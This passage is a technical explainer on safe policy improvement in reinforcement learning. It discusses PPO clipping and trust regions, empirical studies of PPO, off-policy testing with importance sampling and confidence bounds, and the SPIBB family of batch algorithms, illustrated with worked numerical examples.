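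The flat part of the objective removes the incentive to move a ratio further, as the 2017 paper puts it, but nothing pulls a ratio back once it is outside the interval. PPO trains one network to compute the probabilities for all states, so an update meant for one state also changes the probabilities in others. At the start of each round every ratio is 1, so the first gradient step is the same as without clipping. The size of that step depends on the slope and the optimizer's settings, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. The objective also covers only the state-action pairs in the sample.

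*Deep SPI*'s theorem for finite problems uses a hard constraint to keep every ratio inside its interval. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) concludes that PPO neither strictly restricts the ratio nor enforces a trust region, and proposes changes to the clipping function to bring it closer to doing both.

Even if clipping kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, it would not restore the 2015 guarantee. The total variation distance in each state would be at most 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, the penalty at that distance is 396, but the surrogate gain can't exceed 20.

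### Do the algorithms stay in their trust regions?

Engstrom and colleagues measured this on a simulated humanoid robot. They trained TRPO, standard PPO and a PPO with only the core algorithm, and recorded the average KL divergence and the largest importance ratio every 25 updates. The divergence stayed small for all three, but the largest ratio exceeded 1.2, which is the limit in the objective of both PPO versions but not of TRPO. In similar tests by Sun and colleagues, PPO's ratios kept growing during training, while TRPO's stayed within a fixed range.

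Clipping may not be the main reason for PPO's results either. In the 2017 paper's comparison of objectives, on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The best KL penalty scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, because one task went very badly. Engstrom and colleagues then separated the clipping from a set of "code-level" changes in the standard PPO program, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each average in this table:

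| Algorithm | Code-level changes | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| PPO, core only | no | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | no | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO's changes | yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

The code-level changes made more difference than the choice between TRPO and PPO. Engstrom and colleagues also see little difference between PPO with and without clipping. That claim seems a bit strong for Walker2d, where PPO scores 425 points higher with clipping and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

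Tuning is a likely reason why PPO without clipping failed badly in the 2017 comparison but did well in the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues. The 2017 comparison held the other settings fixed, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each version. The learning rates they chose for the version without clipping were four to eight times smaller than for standard PPO, so smaller optimizer steps may have limited the policy changes in place of clipping.

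### Does performance rise steadily?

A policy can stay near its predecessor and still get worse if the estimated direction of improvement is wrong. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, checked this direction for both TRPO and PPO. Standard implementations estimate it from about 2,000 state-action pairs. For the humanoid task, the researchers compared these estimates with a near-exact direction computed from ten million pairs. The correlation was poor, weakened as training went on, and was sometimes zero or negative.

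They also compared the surrogate with the true reward along the direction of each update, using a million state-action pairs to measure the true reward at each point. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Much larger samples mostly fixed this for TRPO, but moving in PPO's update direction still lowered the true reward, so more data per round would not be enough to make PPO's updates match the theory.

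The agents in these experiments still improved over training as a whole. Ilyas and colleagues say they can't explain why, but the reason can't be that each update satisfies the conditions of the 2015 theorem.

### Why a bad update is often temporary

Much of the explanation is probably that the updated policy collects the next samples, as in the telephone example, so they show the results of the actions it now favours. With 2,048 turns per round, a common setting, this happens 488 times in a million turns of training. If an update leads to unfamiliar states, the next round includes them, and the state distribution d^{π′}, which was unknown at the time of the update, is now measured.

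Small steps give this correction time to work. If clipping did hold the ratio to 1.2, the menu's probability could grow by at most a fifth per round, so it would take at least 18 rounds to go from 2% to over half of all calls. A mistaken belief in the menu would be tested against 18 fresh samples along the way, each with more trials of the menu than the one before.

However, new rounds of data correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. A policy seldom takes an action whose value is underestimated, so each round adds little evidence about that action. This was the problem in Kakade and Langford's two-state example.

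Recovery also requires a network that can still learn. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per setting. They varied the number of passes PPO made over each round's data. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. It collapsed sooner with more passes, but also collapsed with fewer passes if training went on long enough.

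They traced the collapse to the network's last hidden layer, whose outputs the policy uses to tell states apart. During training, these outputs varied in fewer and fewer independent ways, and eventually most of the units were inactive for all states. The policy then gave nearly the same, almost uniform action probabilities in every state. Around the time of the collapse, importance ratios fell far below the lower clipping limit.

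A toy case shows how this collapse defeats clipping. Suppose the network represents each of two states, x and y, with a single number, and the same action has a positive advantage in both. If the numbers have the same sign, every update for x also raises the action's probability in y, even after y has reached its clipping limit. If the signs differ, each update for one state lowers the action's probability in the other, and one of the two probabilities can end up below its starting value. Clipping relies on updates for one state having little effect on other states, but in a collapsed network the updates for all states act along the same direction.

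The collapsed agents kept collecting new data, but it didn't help them recover. Moalla and colleagues tested saved copies of the networks on an unrelated fitting task and found that the networks' ability to learn had dropped sharply around the collapse. Penalizing changes in the hidden layer's inputs in each round prevented the collapse in the two games where they examined it most closely. Their networks were small and lacked the normalization layers that many larger models have, so the result may not carry over directly to those models.

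### Language models and stale samples

Reinforcement learning is now a common way to train language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* that the model in use often differs slightly from the trained one, because operators shrink it by removing parts or storing its numbers less precisely. In their tests, removing 20% of one type of internal unit eliminated nearly all of an agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

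The method adds random noise to the model during training, with less noise where the model is more sensitive. The noisy model generates the samples for each round, and the importance ratio compares the new and old models under the same noise. The policy in the denominator is therefore the one that produced the samples.

The accompanying theorem extends the 2015 bound. Let g be the guaranteed gain averaged over the noise, after subtracting the usual penalty, and let σ be the standard deviation of the true gain across noise draws. If g is at least σ√((1−β)/β), then performance under noise does not fall, with probability at least 1−β. For β = 0.05, g must be at least 4.4σ. This probability covers the draw of the noise but not errors in the estimated advantages. The penalty still has (1−γ)² in its denominator, so the guarantee again requires tiny steps. A further theorem, which covers the policy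 reached after a long run of updates, is stricter. To limit the chance of a performance drop larger than a tenth of the return range to 5%, it requires a β of about 0.000005 in each update, which means a g of roughly 450σ.

Wang and colleagues don't run the algorithm at those settings. They use the theorem to decide where to put the noise, estimate the theorem's quantities from the current round's records, and update with ordinary PPO clipping. They report steadier training and better performance under noise on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. These results are evidence for the method, but they don't give each update a stronger guarantee than it has under TRPO.

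Text also makes the distance condition harder to meet. An action here is a whole piece of text, which the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the probabilities for each token shift by a total variation of only 0.001, the total variation over a 100-token reply can reach about 0.095. With γ = 0.99, the 2015 bound can't guarantee any gain once the total variation exceeds about 0.005.

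Long replies take time to generate, so a training system may use samples from a copy of the model that is several updates old. These *stale* samples can increase the penalty in the bound. Suppose a policy μ generated the samples, the model has since had four updates, and a fifth is due. If each update moves the policy by at most α, the new policy can be 5α away from μ. The penalty grows with the square of this distance, so it can be up to 25 times as large as with fresh samples.

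The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose μ gives an action a probability of 2%, the current policy 4% and the new policy 4.4%. The ratio is 1.1 relative to the current policy, well inside the clipping range, but 2.2 relative to μ. If the program divides by the current policy's probability, its average no longer estimates the surrogate for either policy, however many samples it has.

With stale samples from μ, the bound also compares the new policy with μ instead of the current policy, so the new policy can satisfy the bound and still be worse than the current one. If no new samples replace them, μ stays the reference, as the baseline does in the batch problem.

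## High-confidence policy improvement: testing a candidate on past data

A batch learner can test a policy without running it by estimating from past data how well it would perform. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a batch algorithm built around such a test. The user picks a minimum performance and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. In the paper's experiments, the minimum is the baseline's estimated performance, which gives roughly the batch guarantee with a margin of zero. The algorithm has no trust region, so a candidate can differ from the baseline by any amount as long as it passes the test.

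### Split, search, test

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, which is a number that the true performance exceeds with probability at least 1−δ.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

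The split is there because of the multiple comparisons problem. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and a search through thousands of policies would very likely find a lucky one. The test set therefore serves for one test of one policy. (Repeating the whole procedure after each deployment also adds up the risks, to at most kδ over k rounds, a figure that Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected from 2δ.)

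The search in step 2 predicts whether each policy would pass the test, given the size of the test set. It picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those predicted to pass. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit and produce a candidate that fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore search only among mixtures of the initial policy and another policy, using the same formula as conservative policy iteration. With a mixing weight of 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time can end up with a probability anywhere between 20% and 70%. They choose the weight by cross-validation within the training set. Here the guarantee comes from the test, and the weight only makes the candidate more likely to pass.

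### Reweighting old trajectories

The test has to estimate the candidate's performance from trajectories that another policy produced. *Importance sampling* does this by multiplying each recorded return by the importance ratios of all the actions in its trajectory:

$$\hat J(\pi') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi'(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)} .$$

Here G_i is the return of trajectory i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A trajectory that the new policy would produce three times as often as the baseline counts three times. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio, so the method needs no model of the environment. It also works when the recorded states leave out something relevant. However, it needs the probability the baseline gave to each action it chose, and it assumes that the environment has not changed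 since the data was collected.

Unlike the single ratios in PPO, the full product also accounts for the change in which states the policy visits, so this estimate needs no penalty for that change, but it has higher variance.

Suppose a call lasts 20 turns and the new policy doubles the probability of every recorded action. The call's weight is 2^20, or 1,048,576, so it counts as much as about a million calls with a weight of 1. If the new policy makes each action only 1.02 times as likely, the weight is about 1.5. If the new policy had produced the calls, every weight would be 1 and the estimate would be a plain average.

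Weights average 1 over all the trajectories that the baseline could produce, so a weight of a million can come up at most about once in a million trajectories. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives an example that reaches this limit. At each of H steps, the baseline picks one of two actions at random, while the new policy always picks the first. The only reward is 1, for choosing the first action at all H steps, so the new policy's performance is 1. A recorded trajectory has weight 2^H with probability 1/2^H and weight 0 otherwise, so the estimate from n trajectories has variance (2^H − 1)/n. With H = 20 and 1,000 trajectories, the estimate is 0 in 99.9% of batches. If the rewarded sequence appears once, the estimate is about 1,049.

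A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the same example, it gives the correct answer of 1 once the sequence appears in the batch, but that still takes on the order of 2^H trajectories. Thomas and colleagues use this variant to rank candidates, but because it is biased, they don't use it to test them.

Guo and colleagues prove that the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the horizon. Laroche and colleagues omit the "can" when they cite this result, but it matters because the growth rate depends on how much the policies differ. If the baseline takes each of two actions half the time and the new policy takes them 51% and 49% of the time, the variance of the importance weight is 0.008 after 20 turns and only 0.49 after 1,000.

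The effective horizon can also be shorter than the trajectory. Some policies choose among *options*, routines that run for several steps. If the new policy changes only how often it chooses each routine, the ratios inside the routines are all 1, and with routines of at least J steps the worst case falls from 2^H to 2^(H/J). In a simulated taxi task with unreliable position readings, Guo and colleagues found that estimation error was about ten times smaller with options than with single actions. If a telephone system changes only a three-turn routine for asking the date, and each call uses it once, only three ratios matter, however long the call is.

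Guo and colleagues also propose dropping the earliest ratios when this seems to reduce total error. Doing so introduces a bias equal to the covariance between the dropped ratios and the remaining terms, so a lower bound computed from the shortened products is strictly valid only if that covariance is zero.

### Three lower bounds

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to turn the weighted returns into a lower bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, had published the most cautious one earlier that year. It is a *concentration inequality*, which requires only that the trajectories are independent and the weighted returns are not negative. It caps every weighted return at some level c, which can only lower the average, and then subtracts one term for the spread of the sample and another that depends only on c, δ and the number m of test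 trajectories:

$$\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)} .$$

For δ = 0.05 this is about 8.6c/(m−1).

Student's *t-test* assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples. The *bootstrap* draws 2,000 new samples from the data, with replacement, and derives the bound from how much their averages vary, correcting for skew. This method assumes that the original sample resembles the population.

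Thomas and colleagues compared the three by drawing samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, and computing 95% bounds in 100,000 trials. The bounds from the concentration inequality were never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

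When the test's error rate is far below 5%, it also rejects policies that are better than the baseline. For example, the telephone system opens with a menu in 2% of calls. If the test set has 100 calls and the candidate always opens with the menu, every menu call has weight 50 and every other call has weight 0. Two lucky successes with the menu give an estimate of 1.0, the same as in the estimated model, but the standard error is 0.70 and the t-test's bound is −0.17, so the clinic keeps the baseline. To pass, the candidate needs at least five successful menu calls. At the menu's true success rate of 0.3, that happens in fewer than one batch in 2,000. Even if the menu worked every time, which would double the clinic's bookings, the candidate would pass in only about 5% of batches.

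The concentration inequality is even stricter. Counting a weight of 50 in full requires c = 50, which makes the fixed deduction 4.3 for a test set of 100 calls, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Reducing the deduction to 0.1 requires about 4,300 calls.

When bad outcomes are rare, the t-test and the bootstrap can also pass a candidate that should fail. Suppose the user requires a performance of 0.995, and a candidate whose weights are almost exactly 1 succeeds in 99% of calls. In 37% of test sets of 100 calls, every call succeeds. The sample then has almost no spread, so both methods put the lower bound at about 1 and the candidate passes. The concentration inequality still subtracts 0.087, so the candidate fails.

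Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "safe" only when it uses the concentration inequality, and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two methods. They defend the bootstrap by pointing to its wide use in medical research. They also note that if the environment changes over time, the error from assuming the average is normally distributed may be small by comparison.

### Results on small tasks

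The main batch experiment used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With the concentration inequality, the algorithm never changed the policy when given 50 trajectories. It did with 900, and cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400. The t-test needed fewer trajectories, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. Given 5,000 trajectories, all three versions moved directly to an optimal policy, which was a larger change than any trust region would have allowed.

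Thomas and colleagues measured error rates for a version of their method that repeats the test as new trajectories arrive. At δ = 0.05, it wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and never on a small gridworld or on an advertising task built from a large company's data. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten runs. They also found that conservative policy iteration would need more than the 1,400 trajectories on their gridworld plot to change the policy even once, which is consistent with the earlier calculation of hundreds of thousands per update.

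Laroche and colleagues had less success with a variant of the method, which they compared with their own count-based algorithm. They tested it on a 25-square gridworld where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. They used the t-test because they considered the concentration inequality too conservative and the bootstrap too slow. Over 100,000 repetitions, the best compromise between safety and average performance came at δ = 0.9, a confidence of only 10%. At that setting the "lower bound" is about 1.3 standard errors above the estimate, so greater uncertainty raises a policy's score instead of lowering it. The resulting policies were nearly safe, but they stayed well short of optimal even with large batches.

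The variant also differs from the 2015 procedure by using the same test data to compute bounds for eleven mixtures of a learned policy and the baseline, then returning the mixture with the highest bound. This brings back the multiple comparisons problem, so the result is poor evidence about the original method's error rate. It does suggest that at ordinary confidence levels the test accepts too few candidates for the method to be competitive on this task.

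### Confirming a small gain

The weights cause most of the trouble, and changing the policy only slightly seems to avoid it. For the policy that splits its actions 51 to 49, the weights over 20 turns lie between 0.67 and 1.49, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the old records are almost as good as records from the new policy.

The difficulty is that a small step brings a small gain, while the returns vary as much as before. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.5, as when half of all calls end in a booking, and the baseline's performance is known exactly. A 95% one-sided bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. If the true gain is 0.01, the bound on the gain clears zero half the time when

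$$1.645 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.01 ,$$

which gives n ≈ 6,800 test episodes. Clearing it 80% of the time takes about 15,500. For a gain of 0.00125, which was the guaranteed gain of one conservative step in the earlier example, even a 50% chance takes about 433,000.

Confirming this gain by running the new policy would take almost as much data. Every weight would be 1, but the standard deviation of the returns would still be 0.5. Online algorithms don't need this much data because they don't confirm the gain from each small step. Conservative policy iteration tests only the full target, whose advantage was 0.1 in that example, and TRPO and PPO rely on the next round of data instead of a test.

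### Testing the difference instead

Much of the noise in this calculation comes from calls that would go well or badly under either policy. A test can remove this noise by comparing both policies on the same records, using the average of (w_i − 1)G_i as the estimated gain. For the 51-to-49 policy, the standard deviation of (w_i − 1)G_i is at most 0.09, so confirming a gain of 0.01 takes no more than about 220 episodes. Halving the step halves both the gain and the noise, so confirming the smaller step takes about as many episodes.

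The figure of 220 also assumes a baseline that tries both actions equally often. Suppose the menu succeeds 70% of the time and the open question 50%, and the candidate raises the menu's share of calls from 2% to 7%. The gain is again 0.01, but the test needs about 2,400 calls to confirm it half the time, even when it uses the difference. Only about 48 of those calls open with the menu, and they account for nearly all of the noise.

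*Policy Learning with Abstention* applies a test of this kind to problems with one yes-or-no decision per person, such as whether to give a treatment. The algorithm first finds a set of policies whose estimated values are all close to the best. It then builds candidates that abstain for some of the people on whom these policies disagree, leaving those decisions to the baseline. Records where a candidate agrees with the baseline add neither gain nor noise to the estimated difference in value. A bonus for abstaining controls how often a candidate abstains. The algorithm tries five bonuses from 0 to 0.2, tests each candidate on held-out data at a failure probability of δ/5, and adopts the first whose lower bound on the difference is above zero.

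The experiments compared this algorithm with the t-test and concentration-inequality versions of the 2015 method. They also included a simpler competitor, which took the policy with the highest estimated value and applied the same difference test to it. All the data were synthetic, with 200 to 5,000 records per run. At δ = 0.05, over more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstaining algorithm adopted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 records or more, it improved on the baseline more often than the others, and by more on average. With 500 or fewer, the simpler competitor did better, so abstaining seems to help only once there is a moderate amount of data.

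The bound in this algorithm relies on a normal approximation, as the t-test does, so the 5% is a measured result and not a strict guarantee. The setting was also easy for importance sampling because each record had only one decision. The policy that collected the data gave each option a probability of at least 0.1, so no weight could exceed 10. With 20 decisions per record, the same minimum probability would allow weights as large as 10^20.

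## Baseline bootstrapping: changing only what the batch supports

Planning in the estimated model avoids the huge weights of importance sampling, but a few lucky trials of a rare action can make that action look better than it is, as in the telephone example. When Laroche and colleagues tested such planning on their 25-square grid, it sometimes produced policies far worse than the baseline, even from large batches.

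The grid has four actions: up, down, left and right. A move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The only reward is 1, for reaching the corner opposite the start. The baseline's performance of 0.4 corresponds to reaching that corner in roughly 18 moves, and the optimal 0.6 to about 10.

Suppose the goal lies above some square, and the baseline chooses "left" there only once in 1,000 visits. If the single recorded attempt happened to slip upwards, "left" always moves up in the estimated model, while the real "up" works only 75% of the time. The planner therefore picks "left", which mostly moves left in the real grid.

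Across 100,000 repetitions, the planned policies beat the baseline on average, but they stayed well below the optimum, and their average performance did not rise steadily with batch size. The program assigned the lowest possible value to actions that never occurred in the batch, so the planner avoided them. In a larger batch, some of these actions appear once or twice, which is probably why more data could make the results worse.

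### The worst plausible model

One remedy is to plan for every model that the batch doesn't rule out. For a state-action pair with N(s,a) observations, a model P is plausible if its next-state probabilities are close enough to the observed frequencies P̂:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'|s,a)-\hat P(s'|s,a)\big| \le e(s,a), \qquad e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} .$$

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A similar condition limits the rewards. With probability at least 1−δ, the true environment is in this set.

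For the grid and δ = 0.05, e is about 7.2/√N. Two probability distributions cannot differ by more than 2 on this measure, so e places no constraint on a pair with 12 or fewer observations. Reducing e to 0.1 takes about 5,000 observations of the pair.

A *robust* planner picks the policy that performs best in its worst plausible model. On the grid, this produced policies that stayed in the centre, where the batch had the most transitions, and never headed for the goal. The worst case near the goal looked bad because few trajectories covered that area thoroughly. The baseline has to cross the same squares, but a robust planner doesn't account for that.

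In 2016 Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed comparing the two policies within each model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M}\ \big[J(\pi,M)-J(\pi_b,M)\big],$$

where M ranges over the plausible models. This criterion is called *robust baseline regret*. The baseline scores exactly 0 on it, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the true environment is in the set, that policy is no worse than the baseline, with no margin at all. Uncertainty about an action that both policies take equally often also largely cancels.

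They also proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. According to Simão and colleagues, even evaluating the regret of one fixed policy is NP-complete.

To find the worst case for one policy, an algorithm can treat each state-action pair separately and shift as much probability as allowed towards the next state with the lowest value. This does not work for regret, which compares the new policy with the baseline in the same model, because the shift lowers the performance of both policies, so the difference between them can get better or worse. The net effect depends on how often each policy reaches that pair and what it does afterwards, and therefore on the model's probabilities everywhere else.

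Petrik and colleagues offered two approximations. One assumes that the transition probabilities of the baseline's actions contain no error. If the baseline has some chance of taking every action in every state, this assumption covers every state-action pair, and the method becomes ordinary planning. The other, reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), subtracts a penalty κ/√N(s,a) from each estimated reward. On the grid, the theory requires a κ of around 100, but Laroche and colleagues got good results only near 0.003. At 0.004 and above, the policy was too cautious to approach the goal, and at 0.002 and below, the penalty had almost no effect.

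### Keeping the baseline's probabilities for rare actions

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimization by restricting which policies the planner may consider. Their algorithm is called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB):

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the batch.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ observations as uncertain.
3. Give each uncertain action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
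4. In each state, move all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recompute the values in the estimated model and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The algorithm is ordinary planning when N∧ = 0 and returns the baseline when N∧ is unlimited. The restriction adds almost nothing to the running time of policy iteration.

The paper works through one state with four actions. Actions 1 and 4 are uncertain:

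| Action | Estimated value | Uncertain? | Baseline | SPIBB | Lower-only variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The baseline's average estimated value is 2.6. SPIBB can redistribute only the 0.7 probability that the baseline assigns to actions 2 and 3. It moves all of it to action 3, which raises the average to 3.0. A greedy planner would always take action 4, for an estimated value of 4.

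Now suppose that action 4's estimate came from two lucky trials and its true value is 0. The greedy planner then gets 0, the baseline gets 1.8 and SPIBB gets 2.2. SPIBB still beats the baseline by the predicted 0.4 because both policies take action 4 a fifth of the time, so correcting its estimate lowers both of their values by the same amount. SPIBB achieves by construction the cancellation that robust baseline regret was designed for.

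The drawback is that the policy stays the same in any state with fewer than two well-observed actions. In the telephone example, any threshold above 2 leaves the opening unchanged.

The *lower-only variant* in the last column may reduce the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. It goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. Uncertain actions keep their baseline probability if they come before the first well-observed action, which receives all the remaining probability. In the example, action 1 drops to 0 and the average rises to 3.2.

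SPIBB's guarantee doesn't cover this variant, because the variant can do worse than the baseline. In the same state, if action 1 is really worth 8 and the other estimates are right, the baseline gets 3.3 and SPIBB gets 3.7. The variant gets 3.2 because it removed the best action after a few unlucky trials made that action look bad.

### What the safety theorem promises

For SPIBB itself, Laroche and colleagues prove the batch guarantee with the margin

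$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\hat J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi_b)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the gain in the estimated model. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies the planner may choose. If this gain is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

The square root is the error e for a pair observed exactly N∧ times, which is the largest error among the pairs that the algorithm may change. V_max is the largest possible return, and the factor V_max/(1−γ) converts errors in next-state probabilities into a loss of return, since a wrong prediction can lower the return by up to V_max and can recur throughout the horizon. The logarithm contains |S||A| because the error bounds must hold for every pair at once, and 2^|S| because they must hold for every set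 of next states.

One 2 in the factor of 4 is there because the proof allows for an error in the estimated performance of both policies. The other comes from a step that Laroche and colleagues think is looser than necessary, though they have not proved a tighter version.

The theorem covers the whole policy but can ignore errors in the uncertain pairs because its proof groups actions into routines. Each routine starts with a well-observed action and then follows the baseline's uncertain actions, if any, until the next well-observed action. SPIBB only chooses among these routines. The baseline collected the data and took the uncertain actions with the same probabilities as SPIBB does, so the batch contains the routines' outcomes with the right frequencies. SPIBB therefore needs a good estimate of where each routine leads, but not of where each uncertain action inside it leads.

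In an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues, the guarantee depended on the least-observed state-action pair in the batch. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, some pair was so rare that this theorem would have guaranteed nothing. SPIBB's guarantee depends instead on N∧, which the user chooses. The user can always set N∧ high enough for safety, but then there may be no pairs left to change.

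### Eight million observations per pair

Laroche and colleagues also give a condition under which ordinary planning is safe, adapted from Petrik and colleagues. Every pair needs at least

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

observations. For the grid, |S| = 25, |A| = 4, γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, which gives about 8.2 million observations of each pair, or 820 million in total. The largest batch in the experiments had 10,000 trajectories, which is only a few hundred thousand moves.

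SPIBB's own theorem has a constant four times as large, so it requires about 33 million observations before any estimated gain is counted. An estimated gain of 0.2, which is the true gap between the baseline and the optimum, would reduce this to 3.6 million.

The experiments use thresholds of about 5 to 20. The first term of ζ is about 128 at N∧ = 20 and about 256 at N∧ = 5, on a grid where no policy can score above 1, so the theorem gives no protection at these settings. It explains why copying the baseline helps, but the evidence that a threshold of 20 is safe comes entirely from simulations. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) checked the bounds of several provably safe algorithms in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* and also concluded that these bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

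Part of the 8.2 million comes from ignorance about the environment. The factor 2^25 allows any move to end in any of the 25 squares. If the user knows that a move has at most four outcomes, the factor becomes 2^4 and the requirement falls to about 3.5 million per pair. If the user also knows that the chances of slipping are the same in every square and direction, every move on the grid is evidence about the same four probabilities. The same formula then requires about 2.1 million moves in total, instead of 820 million. Simão and Spaan developed versions of SPIBB for *factored* problems, where a state consists of several variables and many states can share data in a similar way.

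Knowledge of this kind doesn't affect the factor 1/(ζ²(1−γ)²), which is 40,000 here. Halving the margin still quadruples the data required, and so does doubling the horizon if V_max stays the same. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth that can occur with importance sampling.

### Results on the grid and on random problems

To measure safety, Laroche and colleagues averaged the performance of the worst 1% of runs. By this measure, ordinary planning often fell far below the baseline. SPIBB stayed at or above it, apart from slight losses when the threshold N∧ was low and the batch had only 10 trajectories. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was more cautious on small batches but still came close to the optimum on large ones. RaMDP, tuned to 0.003, had excellent average performance but some disastrous runs on small batches.

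The lower-only variant did better than SPIBB on both average performance and safety, despite having no guarantee. Laroche and colleagues argue that this is because a reasonable baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions. An action is then usually rare because it is bad, so removing it does little harm.

They checked this by collecting the data with a random policy while keeping the same baseline for comparison. The variant lost its advantage, and SPIBB did slightly better. Neither was completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. Ordinary planning became safe at 100 trajectories because a random policy leaves few pairs with only one or two observations. Ordinary planning therefore failed on the original data mainly because the baseline tried its actions so unevenly.

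The next test used randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions, where each action leads to one of four states. Laroche and colleagues also generated the baselines, whose performance ranged from 10% to 90% of the way from random behaviour to the optimum. With the worst baselines, ordinary planning and RaMDP performed better on average and were safer than SPIBB, which was too cautious on small batches. Only the SPIBB algorithms performed acceptably in their worst 1% of runs when the baselines were best.

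"Acceptable" here includes some losses. Laroche and colleagues describe a normalized score of −0.5 as still good, on a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the optimum 1. For a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal performance, that is a loss of 5% of that distance. They say their theorem predicts such losses, but with a threshold of 10 its bound allows losses more than 200 times the largest possible return, so it hardly counts as a prediction.

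The researchers could compare thresholds because they knew the true environment and could measure every policy in it. A clinic with only a log of calls can't do that. This is less of a problem for SPIBB than for RaMDP, because SPIBB was safe over a wide range of thresholds, while RaMDP worked well on the grid only in a narrow band of penalties.

### A budget for change in each state

A threshold treats 19 observations and none as equally uninformative, and 20 as sufficient for any change. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. A policy is allowed if, in every state,

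$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi'(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\big| \le \varepsilon .$$

Any probability can change, but a change to a rare action uses more of the budget ε. Unlike a trust region, this limit loosens as the number of observations grows.

In the four-action state, suppose the error is 1/√N and the batch has 100 observations each of actions 2 and 3 and four each of actions 1 and 4. The error is then 0.1 for actions 2 and 3 and 0.5 for actions 1 and 4. Shifting probability m from action 2 to action 3 uses 0.2m of the error budget, and shifting it from action 2 to action 4 uses 0.6m. A budget of 0.1 allows the entire 0.4 to move from action 2 to action 3, which uses 0.08. Alternatively, it allows action 4 to rise from 0.2 to about 0.37, which SPIBB with a threshold of 5 would forbid.

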